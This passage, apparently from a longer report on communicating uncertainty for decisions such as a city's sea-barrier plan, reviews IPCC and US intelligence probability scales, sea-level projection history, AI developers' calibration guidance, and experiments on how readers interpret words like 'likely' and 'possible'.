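Still, the objection is less serious than it seems. Deciding that a possibility deserves a test is a much weaker judgment than giving it a probability, and people who disagree about the probability can often agree on the test. Giving every scenario equal weight would not avoid the problem either. With one moderate scenario and one high one, equal weights make p one half. If someone splits the high scenario into three according to how fast the ice melts, p rises to 0.75, the point where the raisable wall loses its lead over the high wall, though nobody has learned anything. A threshold keeps the judgment about likelihood visible, so the council can argue about it. The advisor should also list the scenarios it left out and explain why, since it has in effect set their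 probabilities to zero.

Theory can identify the information a decision needs. For the barrier, this is a pair of thresholds, the conditions under which the plan fails, and the chance of acting too late. But theory cannot show how readers will interpret that information. A councillor who hears that the raisable wall is best "between 6% and 75%" might easily mistake that range for the advisor's estimate of the chance of a high rise.

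## Institutional practice: written rules for stating uncertainty

Some institutions that advise governments try to prevent such misreadings with written rules that fix what certain words mean and when authors may use them. The most detailed public set belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for 195 governments. A city planning a sea barrier would probably start from the IPCC's projections, and the IPCC has struggled for decades to describe what the ice sheets might do.

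### From evidence to confidence to likelihood

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) contains four pages of rules that set out a three-step procedure.

First, a chapter's writing team rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research point the same way. Ten studies that all use one family of ice-sheet models could agree perfectly but would not be independent in this sense.

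Second, they combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. More evidence and more agreement should go with higher confidence, but there is no formula, and authors can reasonably assign different levels to the same pair of ratings. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they give only the ratings. They should reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for matters of major concern, and explain why they are including such findings.

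Third, they add a probability if they can support one with statistics, model results or the judgment of experts. They should normally have high or very high confidence in the finding, and in that case they need not state the confidence level. So a bare "very likely" in an IPCC report implies that the evidence behind it is good. Authors can give the probability in numbers or use a term from this scale:

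| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap because most of the terms set only one limit. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so anything very likely is also likely. Authors whose evidence supports a lower limit of 66% but not 90% can use "likely" without claiming that the true probability is below 90%. In this respect "likely" works like the imprecise probabilities of decision theory. Mastrandrea and colleagues treat the limits as fuzzy and prefer actual numbers wherever authors know enough to give them.

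Authors may not use the middle term, "about as likely as not", to express a lack of knowledge, because it implies that they have evidence for a probability between 33% and 66%. An author who has no idea whether an ice shelf will collapse, for example, should instead report the ratings for evidence and agreement.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also list six situations, from a quantity that scientists barely understand to one with a full probability distribution, and match each with a way of reporting it. For the city's storm surges, which have a long record, authors would give the distribution, including the rare extremes. For the total rise in sea level, they might give a range, explain what determines its limits, and estimate how much the structure of the models adds to the uncertainty. For an ice process that nobody can yet measure or model well, they would assign no confidence level but would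 explain what governs the process and which indicators matter. If the quantity could move in either direction, they would describe the conditions for each. A city choosing triggers for raising a wall could use that answer, even though it contains no probability.

Authors can also give separate ratings for whether an event will happen and what would follow if it did. Scientists might be very sure that the sea would rise by more than a metre if a certain part of Antarctica lost its ice, but have little idea whether it will lose that ice. A single combined rating would be low, and readers would not learn that the link between the ice loss and the rise is well established.

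Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each chapter author write down a private estimate before the group talks, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They warn that experts usually underestimate the uncertainty that comes from having the wrong model. The chapter must contain a "traceable account" of the evidence and reasoning behind each key finding, so that a reader who doubts a label can check where it came from.

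### A note from 2010 that is still in use

The IPCC's first two assessments, in 1990 and 1995, had no common rules, and each team of authors described uncertainty in its own way. The climate researchers Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first guidance in 2000, for the Third Assessment. The 2005 version, for the Fourth, attached numbers to the confidence levels, so "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The three working groups still described uncertainty differently, and the group on cutting emissions used only the ratings for evidence and agreement.

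Mastrandrea and colleagues removed the numbers in 2010 and told authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. A precise Bayesian would object that a person's confidence that a finding is true is a probability. The change makes more sense if confidence describes how good the evidence is, which Keynes called weight. But the note defines it as confidence in the "validity" of a finding, which could mean either how probable the finding is or how good the evidence for it is.

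The IPCC kept the 2010 rules for the Sixth Assessment so that its findings would be comparable with those of the Fifth. It does not appear to have replaced them for the Seventh, which began in July 2023. The background paper for two IPCC workshops held in February 2026, the *Workshop on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems* and a companion workshop on methods, still cites the 2010 note as the guidance for confidence statements. One aim of the methods workshop was to recommend how systematic reviews could improve assessments of uncertainty.

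At least one proposal would update the IPCC guidance. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), including Mastrandrea, complain that confidence statements often rest on report authors' judgment rather than a process others could repeat. They want report authors to derive the ratings from systematic reviews where these exist. But the proposal covers only quantitative studies of what past climate policies achieved, and a systematic review would help little with a question on which almost nobody has published.

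### How authors apply the rules

The three special reports that the IPCC published in 2018 and 2019, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice, show how authors apply the rules. Each has a short summary for policymakers, which governments approve line by line. The two summaries from 2019 contain about 11 of the official uncertainty terms per page, compared with an average of 4.3 in the Fourth Assessment. Confidence levels make up between 79% and 98.5% of the terms in the three summaries. Ratings of evidence and agreement, which authors are supposed to use for the matters they understand least, make up at most 1.5%.

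Those ratings and statements of low confidence are still common in the chapters, but they drop out of the summary, so decision makers see the least of what the authors don't know. In interviews with 14 authors and IPCC officials, the authors defended this. They said that space in a summary is scarce, and one expected governments to ask why a report included findings in which its authors had little confidence. That is a fair question about a minor finding but a poor reason to leave out an ice process that could double the height of the wall a city needs. Some of the authors accepted that policymakers should hear about low-confidence findings that matter to them.

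The interviews also showed that authors disagree about how confidence and likelihood are related. Most thought that a likelihood term describes the result of a particular model or statistical analysis, and that authors must then judge separately whether to believe that result. But one treated "very confident" and "very likely" as expressing about the same trust in a finding. If 95% of model runs show a sea-level rise of over half a metre, "very likely" could describe the model runs or the authors' beliefs about how much the sea will rise. These are the same only if the models are right. Only two of the 14 interviewees had worked on a physical-science report, so the interviews don't establish how common each view is among physical scientists, who use likelihood terms most.

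Time pressure also made the labels less reliable. Some chapter teams wrote their text first and added the uncertainty terms once they knew which findings would go into the summary, almost the reverse of the procedure in the guidance.

A larger survey, reported in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022), asked IPCC authors to use the terms themselves. The researchers contacted authors in 2018, and 346 opened the questionnaire, although many skipped questions. Among physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the guidance, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. Some of the difference may come from the subject matter rather than carelessness. One respondent asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" A probability scale is of little use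 when experts disagree about which framework to use.

Kause and colleagues then gave the authors combinations of evidence and agreement and asked what confidence level each should get. The guidance is to give no level when evidence and agreement are both low, but only 12% declined to do so. The survey may have encouraged people to give a level by asking for one, though declining was an option. The result still suggests that people who have a scale in front of them will use it even where the rules tell them not to.

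The authors also had to turn phrases such as "likely (medium confidence)" into a range of probabilities. Kause and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it fell within the official range.

| Phrase | Official range | Answers within it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

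Under the rules, the confidence level should not change the range. But when report authors saw "medium confidence", they moved both ends of their ranges towards 50%. This is sensible if the reader only half trusts the source, but it is a mistake if whoever wrote the finding already allowed for the weak evidence by choosing "likely" over "very likely", because the reader then discounts it a second time. Other readers have had less practice with the scale, and separate experiments have studied them.

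One solution would be to attach the confidence level to the range. Kause and colleagues mention a suggestion by the philosophers Bradley, Helgeson and Hill that wider ranges should carry higher confidence, because they are more likely to contain the true value. An advisor could then show the city how confidence falls as the range narrows by saying, "We have high confidence that the rise will be between 0.3 and 2 metres, and medium confidence that it will be between 0.5 and 1."

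### Ice that the IPCC could not quantify

Sea level is the best-documented case of what happens to statements of uncertainty after publication. In *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) trace projections from the research literature, through the IPCC, to the regional assessments and planning rules that rely on them.

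The main difficulty is the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. Most of it rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold it in place, so warmer air and water could make it lose ice quickly. The glaciologist John Mercer warned of this in 1978 and added that nobody could tell whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic. But the first three IPCC assessments left rapid ice loss out of their projections and described a large contribution from Antarctica as unlikely. The 1995 assessment said that a lack of knowledge limited the ability to quantify the risk, then in the next sentence called the likelihood of a major rise by 2100 low. When an advisor gives a probability after admitting there is no basis for one, the reader still comes away with the probability.

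By the Fourth Assessment, in 2007, satellites and field teams had seen ice behave in ways that the models could not explain. The report concluded that the likelihood of faster ice flow could not be assessed, and it gave neither a best estimate nor a likely range for sea level rise. Its table for policymakers showed model results from 0.18 to 0.59 metres across all the emissions scenarios, under a heading stating that they excluded rapid changes in ice flow. The text added that the upper figures would grow by 0.1 to 0.2 metres if ice flow increased in step with temperature, that larger values could not be ruled out, and that no upper bound could be set.

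Some people praised the authors for refusing to give a range they could not defend. Others thought a table that included some ice processes but left out others would confuse readers. Both had a point. Kopp and colleagues think some users may have planned from the table alone and taken 0.59 metres as the worst case. But British and Dutch experts acted on the warning by building their own high-end scenarios for contingency planning.

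The Fifth Assessment, in 2013, went back to giving likely ranges for sea-level rise. Because the models might share faults, it called the range covering the middle 90% of their results only "likely", as a footnote explained. A later letter from its authors to the journal *Science* clarified that "likely" here meant a probability of about 66%, rather than the usual "at least 66%". The report added a caveat that the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea substantially above the range, but it gave medium confidence that the extra rise would not exceed several tenths of a metre this century.

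Kopp and colleagues checked how eight national and state assessments used these figures. Four of them (Canada, Connecticut, the Netherlands and North Carolina) treated the likely range as having a 90% probability. Three used the standard definition of 66% to 100%. Only the British team, which included an IPCC author, used the intended meaning. The difference matters to anyone building a sea wall because, if the remaining probability is split evenly between the two ends, a 90% range leaves a 5% chance that the sea will rise above its top, while a 66% range leaves a 17% chance.

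The assessments also made little use of the IPCC's caveat about Antarctica. All except North Carolina's considered a collapse in some way, but only four acknowledged the caveat, and three of those four had an IPCC author on the team. Kopp and colleagues conclude that most regional experts knew about the danger, but often from other sources. A city that relied only on the IPCC's report could easily have missed it.

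American states then tried several ways of keeping the warning with the numbers. In 2017, California's scientists added a column to their table of probabilities for an extreme scenario, a global rise of 2.5 metres by 2100, without assigning it a probability. Maryland's scientists moved the projections from a more speculative ice model out of a table and into the text because they worried that readers would give them the same weight as the better-supported ones. New Jersey's scientists merged projections from different methods and reported, for example, the height that the sea had less than a 17% chance of exceeding under every method.

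California's officials simplified the scientists' table further for planners by drawing boxes around certain columns. For projects where the state can tolerate some risk, they recommended planning for the 83rd percentile, the height that the sea has a 17% chance of exceeding. For projects where it can tolerate almost none, they recommended the extreme scenario. Planners can use that scenario without knowing its probability, since the choice depends on how bad a failure would be. But its column comes after a row of ever smaller probabilities, so readers could easily assume that it has a still smaller one, when it has none assigned. The scenario's figure of 2.5 metres was not a fixed limit either. The federal government had proposed it in 2017 as the highest plausible rise, and in 2022 cut the top of its range to 2.0 metres.

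### What the Sixth Assessment changed

The Sixth Assessment, in 2021, tried to show both kinds of uncertainty in the same tables and charts. It calculated several probability distributions for sea level, each from a different way of projecting ice loss, and combined them in a *probability box*, or p-box. For each percentile, the box runs from the lowest value in any of the distributions to the highest, so it is wider when the methods disagree more. Suppose one distribution puts the middle 66% of its probability between 0.4 and 0.8 metres, and another puts it between 0.6 and 1.5. The box then runs from 0.4 to 1.5 metres, and under either distribution the rise has at least a 66% chance of falling inside it.

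The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report uses two probability boxes for sea-level rise. The first includes only processes that can be projected with at least medium confidence, and it provides the report's likely ranges of 0.32 to 0.62 metres by 2100 if emissions are low and 0.63 to 1.01 metres if they are very high. The second adds an expert survey and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. The report attaches no likelihood to this second box because confidence in it is low, but prints it beside the first. The summary for policymakers warns that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and 5 metres by 2150, cannot be ruled out if emissions are very high.

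The table shows how the figures for the highest emissions scenario changed. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because the starting dates and scenarios differ and "range" did not always mean the same thing.

| Report | Range in the main projections | Warning about faster ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Assessment (2007) | 0.26–0.59 m by the 2090s | 0.1–0.2 m more if ice flow grows with temperature; no upper bound |
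| Fifth Assessment (2013) | 0.52–0.98 m by 2100 | Up to several tenths of a metre more |
| Special report on oceans and ice (2019) | 0.61–1.10 m by 2100 | Substantially higher values possible |
| Sixth Assessment (2021) | 0.63–1.01 m by 2100 | Approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150 |

The main range barely moved after 2013, while the warning went from several tenths of a metre to about one metre. A city that looked only at the ranges would have thought little had changed. The disagreement is far larger for 2300. With very high emissions, projections that include collapsing ice cliffs run from 9.5 to 16.2 metres, compared with 1.7 to 6.3 metres for the other methods. As with the two surveys of deaths in Iraq, the ranges do not overlap, and averaging them would produce a figure that neither side supports.

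In the new format, every distribution in the first box is also in the second, so the second must be at least as likely to contain the true value. Yet the second is labelled "low confidence", the reverse of what Bradley, Helgeson and Hill suggest. The label refers to the evidence for the added ice processes, but a planner could reasonably take it as a reason to ignore the wider range.

The name of the high curve in the chart is more troubling. The curve is called a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline, a phrase defined to include outcomes whose probability is "not well known". Kopp and colleagues say this second meaning is the one that matters for the ice. But few people look up the definition of a phrase that seems clear, and most would conclude that the probability is low. The 1995 report made much the same claim without evidence.

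Another change, probably more useful to a city that plans in steps, was to publish charts of when the sea might pass certain heights, from 0.5 to 2.0 metres, as well as how high it might be in a given year. For the smaller heights, the uncertainty is mostly about when the sea will reach them, not whether it will. A city that has to start raising its wall once the sea reaches 42 centimetres can use such a chart to see how soon that might be.

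Many of Kopp and colleagues worked on the Sixth Assessment or the American reports, so they are not neutral judges here. They say that whether the new approach works still needs study. Their evidence comes from documents, which can show what authors intended and, where a regional team recorded its interpretation, how other experts understood them. Such evidence cannot show what a council member understood, or whether a different table would have led to a different wall.

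### Rules for intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts had the same trouble with words much earlier. In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they'd had in mind when they agreed on the phrase. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent proposed fixed meanings for such phrases. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12, and so on down to "almost certainly not", which would mean 7%, give or take about 5.

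Kent's ranges had gaps between them, and many of his colleagues resisted putting numbers on their words. But the idea survived, and the US intelligence community now has an official scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of standards for analysts whose 2015 version introduced these ranges:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
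| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |

These ranges meet at the edges but do not overlap, so "likely" excludes both 40% and 90%. It therefore tells the reader more than the IPCC's "likely" does, but the analyst has to know more to use it. No single term fits if the analyst is sure only that the probability is above 66%. Neither scale has a term for the range of 5% to 40% that the city's advisor might give for a high rise in sea level, so the advisor would have to state the numbers.

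The scales also conflict. An event with a 60% probability is "likely" for an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" for an IPCC author. At 85%, the analyst would write "very likely" and the IPCC author "likely". Language models learn from both kinds of report, and from far more text that follows neither scale. An AI advisor that uses these words should therefore put the numerical probability next to them.

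American analysts must also state their confidence in a judgment separately from its likelihood. Their confidence depends on their sources and reasoning. The directive forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but IPCC authors often do so. The survey by Kause and colleagues gives some reason to prefer the American rule, since authors who saw the two together let one influence the other. But the survey did not test separate sentences, which might have had the same effect.

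For deep uncertainty, the most useful part of the directive is separate from the scale. Analysts are supposed to explain what causes their uncertainty, such as old or incomplete information, and how far a judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change their minds. They can do all this without giving a probability. However, the scale has no term for a likelihood that nobody can estimate. The 2007 estimate on Iraq explained that "may be" and "suggest" had that meaning, but the 2015 table has no equivalent terms.

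### Rules that AI developers write for their models

Companies that build AI advisors have begun to publish rules for stating uncertainty. In the 2025 versions of its *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does, and to take particular care when a mistake could do serious harm. It ranks responses from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong.

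The ranking works well for questions with known answers. Nobody knows which answers are right about sea level in 2100, so a model can't use the ranking to decide how much to hedge. A confident guess that turned out to be correct would rank highest, even though the model had no grounds for confidence.

OpenAI distinguishes between a model's ignorance and everyone's. Its list of reasons for uncertainty includes a model's doubts about its own knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, and questions that nobody can answer with certainty because they are subjective or lack a scientific consensus. But OpenAI does not ask for different wording in each case. It suggests natural phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", allows a percentage if someone asks for one, and says that a model can explain the source of its uncertainty where relevant. A model could follow this guidance and still tell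 the city, "I think the rise will be about 0.8 metres." That sounds like one advisor's modesty, and the city would not learn from it that glaciologists disagree.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be *calibrated*. Claude should hold beliefs as strongly as the evidence and reasoning support, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific bodies, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It should also acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant. In a passage on even-handedness, Anthropic distinguishes questions with clear evidence, which Claude should answer plainly, from those where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous.

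That comes close to distinguishing missing knowledge from deep uncertainty, but its purpose is fairness between opposing views. Anthropic does not say what calibration requires when the evidence supports no particular degree of belief. A precise Bayesian would see no gap, because on that view Claude always has some degree of belief and should report it. Anyone who thinks the honest answer is sometimes a range, or no number at all, will find the instruction to be calibrated incomplete.

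Neither company prescribes a fixed scale, which is probably right for everyday conversation, since few people want a confidence rating with a recipe. For advice on a decision like the barrier, it would be easy to copy the IPCC's more specific rules on what to write when no probability can be given. A rule for AI advisors could reserve "I don't know" for facts that the advisor lacks, and require a different statement when everyone lacks the answer, such as "Glaciologists disagree about whether these ice cliffs will collapse, and I can't give you a defensible probability."

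## Experiments on how readers interpret probability words

A fixed scale helps only if readers understand its words roughly as the writers meant them. Kause and colleagues found that even IPCC authors often misread labels such as "likely (medium confidence)". Someone who sees "very likely" in a newspaper may not know that a scale exists. Psychologists have tested how ordinary readers interpret these words, usually with the same simple experiment.

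### The standard experiment

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 people around the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. In one of them, heat waves were "very likely" to become more frequent. For each sentence, participants used a slider to estimate the probability the report's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest they might have meant. Some participants saw only the sentences, others could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a range of probabilities printed beside each probability term.

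| Word | Official range | Median answer, no number in the sentence | Median answer, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When no numbers were printed, 53% of participants' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's official range, and the typical reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Printing the range reduced the share of estimates outside it to 41%. A quarter of the participants put "very likely" below 70%, and Budescu and colleagues find it hard to believe that the IPCC's authors meant anything so low.

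The researchers had reversed four of the sentences to get enough negative words, which produced double negatives (it is very unlikely that heat waves will *not* become more frequent). These might have caused some of the trouble, but they were probably not the main cause, because the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word.

The same three researchers repeated the experiment in 2012 with a representative sample of Americans. In 2014, joined by a fourth, they ran it again with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, collecting almost 11,000 responses. Budescu (2016) reports in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that readers in every sample thought the probabilities were closer to 50% than the authors intended. In an example from Fordham University, where Budescu works, only a small minority read "very likely" in the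 heat-wave sentence as above 90%, and the vast majority took it to mean around 70%. The table shows how many best estimates in the 2014 study fell within the official range.

| Word | No number in the sentence | Range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |

Printing the numerical range in the sentence roughly doubled the correct readings of the two extreme words, but most answers still fell outside that range. Someone who reads "very likely (greater than 90%)" and answers 75% has probably not misunderstood the word. Some participants may have overlooked the number, and others may have given their own estimate of the claim's probability because the slider had no separate place to record disagreement.

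Another way to close the gap is to change the scale. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built ranges from the numbers people attach to the words in daily life. About 40% of British and Australian answers fell within ranges based on American answers, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. Part of this gain is automatic, because the new ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are wider. If the IPCC adopted the new ranges, it would also lose a way of saying "above 90%" in words.

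### Words, numbers or both

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Verbal probabilities* (2019), using American intelligence analysts' scale. Their 924 participants, about half of them Australian, read eight sentences from American intelligence reports in one of four formats. The researchers scored each answer by how much the participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a participant thought "very unlikely" meant 1% to 15% and the official range was 5% to 20%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, an overlap of 53%.

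| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates in the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the mouse is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up had little effect because fewer than half of the participants used them. Explaining an AI advisor's vocabulary on a help page would probably have little effect for the same reason.

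Wintle and colleagues, like Budescu, found that putting a numerical range in the sentence works much better than putting it in a separate table. Both also found that readers interpret the most extreme terms as closer to 50% than intended, but their results differ for milder terms. Wintle's participants put "likely" at 73% and "unlikely" at 29% on average, slightly further from 50% than the midpoints of the official ranges. In Budescu's 2012 survey, the averages were 54% and 44%.

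The scales explain some of the difference in scores. The IPCC's "likely" runs from 66% to 100%, so readers can miss it only by answering too low, and every miss looks like a pull towards the middle. The intelligence scale's "likely" runs from 55% to 80%, which is about where many people put the word without a scale. But the scales don't explain why one set of readers answered 73% and the other 54%. Wintle and colleagues suggest that the subject matter or the way each scale presents its numbers may be responsible. The participants also differed. Wintle's had volunteered to receive news of a research project, while Budescu's were a cross-section of the American public.

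Neither experiment tested numbers without words, but a later one did. In it, 1,202 adults in the United States and Canada saw NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60% to 90% and "unlikely" means 10% to 40%. Each then read one forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (or die), expressed as a word, a word with its range, or the range alone. The range alone conveyed the intended probability as well as the word and range together, and both did far better than the word alone.

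Participants who saw only a word gave almost the same median answer for "likely" and "unlikely", about 50%, although they had looked at the scale moments earlier. Many had answered exactly 50%, and without them the medians moved into the official ranges. About 11% gave 50% as their best estimate and also as the lowest and highest possible values, compared with 0.3% in each of the other two formats. The researchers suspect that some people do not connect such words with numbers at all. The forecast's wording may also have contributed, because it was about *half* of the civilians, and readers given no other number could easily have used that one. Since each person judged a single forecast about a single crisis, the clustering at 50% may not be typical.

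Budescu recommends printing a word and a range together, while the NATO experiment suggests that the word could be dropped. Research on medicines gives some support for dropping it. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "common" put its chance at 34% on average, compared with 8% for those who saw the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18% and 2%. In a study of a cancer treatment, people overestimated the risks even when they saw only a number, but overestimated them much more when the number came with a word such as "common".

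The combined format can also mislead. The range in "unlikely (0–33%)" defines the word, but a reader could easily take it for an estimate of the event's probability. After a claim about an ice sheet, it would look as though someone had worked out that the probability was no more than 33%. Budescu and colleagues suggest adjusting the range to the evidence for each claim, and readers notice the difference. In the 2009 experiment, when the printed range for "very likely" was five points wide, the range that readers thought the authors might have meant shrank from 23 points to 11.

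### How much readers differ

*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 that had asked people to put numbers on probability words. The averages for 35 expressions spread fairly evenly across the scale, from 7% for "impossible" through 50% for "perhaps" and 62% for "reasonably possible" to 95% for "definite". But these averages hide disagreement between the studies, which differed by more than chance would explain for 29 of the 35 expressions. Most of the participants were students or medical staff, and about half of the studies presented the words without any context, so the averages are a rough guide to what a city council would understand.

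Interpretations of "likely" show that a typical value is a poor guide to how people understand the word. One of these interpretations comes from *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of people in Scotland who use avalanche forecasts.

| What people read | Typical reading of "likely" |
|---|---|
| The word by itself, mostly Australian volunteers | 75% |
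| American intelligence reports, mostly Australian volunteers | 73% |
| Climate sentences, University of Illinois (no numbers) | 67% |
| Avalanche terms, Scotland | 59% |
| Climate sentences, American public | 54% |
| Forecast about civilians, United States and Canada (word alone) | About 50% |

Individuals within a study differ even more. In the avalanche study, the answers for "possible", "likely" and "very likely" together covered almost the whole scale. Vogel and colleagues mention earlier research in which people's numbers for "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%.

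Each person tends to use these words consistently, which may be why people don't notice that others use them differently. When researchers asked doctors for a range that would include 90% of other doctors' readings of a phrase, the ranges included less than 65% on average. Two councillors could therefore agree that a damaging flood is "likely", vote together, and never find out that one meant 55% and the other 90%.

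### Context and prior belief

Some of this variation is sensible. A person who hears that rain is "unlikely" may still take an umbrella in London but not in Madrid, because they interpret the word using what they already know about each city. Doctors sometimes tell a patient, to be polite, that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and many patients correct for this. Someone who expects bad news to come in mild language might take a "possible" flood to mean a probable one, even if the advisor was not being polite.

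Wintle and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters, who learn to associate particular phrases with particular numbers, still changed their interpretations with context as much as other people did. Vagueness about an event can also affect how people interpret the word for its probability. In the 2009 experiment, participants gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about 4 metres of sea-level rise. The first event leaves readers to decide what counts as extreme, so an advisor should define the event before choosing a word for its probability.

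Prior beliefs are a more serious problem for public decisions. In the 2012 survey, people's readings of the IPCC's words varied with their politics and their views on climate change, and those who believed more strongly in climate change tended to think the predictions stated higher probabilities. The evidence is mixed, though. The smaller 2009 experiment found no consistent pattern of this kind, and Wintle and colleagues found no link between political orientation and best estimates, but they asked only how liberal or conservative people were, not what they thought about the conflicts in the forecasts. In the sea barrier case, a council already split over climate policy could interpret the same word as two different probabilities. Printing numbers helped in the 2012 survey, whatever people believed.

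### The direction of a word

Two phrases can suggest the same probability but push a decision in opposite directions. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen calls this *directionality*. "A chance" and "possible" draw attention to how the event might happen, while "unlikely" and "uncertain" draw attention to how it might not.

In an address to decision researchers, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen (2025) describes an early demonstration. One forecaster says it is "possible" that the oil price will reach $20, and another says it is "not quite certain". Two-thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when other participants learned that the price had reached $20, two-thirds thought the first forecaster had been more right. A good way to test whether a phrase points toward or away from an outcome is to ask people to finish a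 sentence that uses it. People complete "it is possible that oil prices will go up, because" with reasons for a rise, such as greater demand, but complete the "not quite certain" version with reasons against one, such as new oil fields.

A phrase's direction also affects decisions. Teigen and Wibecke Brun described to participants a migraine patient considering a new treatment. Nearly all recommended it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when told this was "quite uncertain", although people took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30% to 35%. Of those given a numerical probability instead, 58% recommended it.

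The IPCC's scale uses negative words for low probabilities, which is awkward when the event is a disaster. In a series of experiments with Americans and British students, other researchers replaced terms like "unlikely" with positive ones like "a small probability". Readers inferred similar probabilities, but in a role-playing task those given the positive terms made more cautious decisions and less often failed to take precautions that turned out to be needed. Participants also trusted the positive terms more, but found the negative ones more useful for making a decision. An advisor could describe a 10% chance of rapid ice loss as "unlikely" or as "a small chance", but neither wording is neutral, and the second would probably make the council more willing to pay for a high wall. Readers also agree less about what negative words mean. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, best estimates for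 "unlikely" varied considerably more than those for "likely".

### Why "possible" is so unstable

"Possible" was the most studied expression in the meta-analysis, and it is one of the hardest to match to a probability. Teigen told students about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. When asked to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win", 80% wrote $1,000. They also wrote $1,000 when the sentence used "almost impossible" instead. So the students used "possible" for a chance of one in a thousand, while users of avalanche forecasts took it to mean 35% on average.

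People use "possible" differently when the question is how much rather than whether. Teigen and colleagues showed people how long a sample of computer batteries had lasted and asked them to complete sentences about a battery's life. People tended to complete sentences containing "can" or "possible" with extreme values that had a very low probability. An advisor that tells a city council the sea "can" rise by 2 metres may mean that this is the highest rise it considers plausible, but a councillor who is used to "possible" meaning about one in three could think the rise is much more likely than the advisor meant.

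Similarly, people seem to call an amount "likely" when it is typical, whatever its probability. In another study, participants saw a probability distribution for the cost of a highway. Although a cost between 100 and 110 million dollars had only a 16% chance, 79% called it "likely" because it was in the middle of the distribution. Few used the word for the lowest or the highest costs, each of which also had a 16% chance.

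Official scales define their probability words for events that either happen or don't, so they give no guidance on using those words with estimates of a quantity. If an advisor writes that the sea will "likely rise by about 0.8 metres", the IPCC's definition of "likely" would imply a probability of at least 66%, but many readers would take the sentence to mean only that 0.8 metres is a central estimate. "The sea is likely to rise by more than 0.8 metres" avoids this problem, because the rise will either exceed 0.8 metres or it won't.

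### When there is no number to recover

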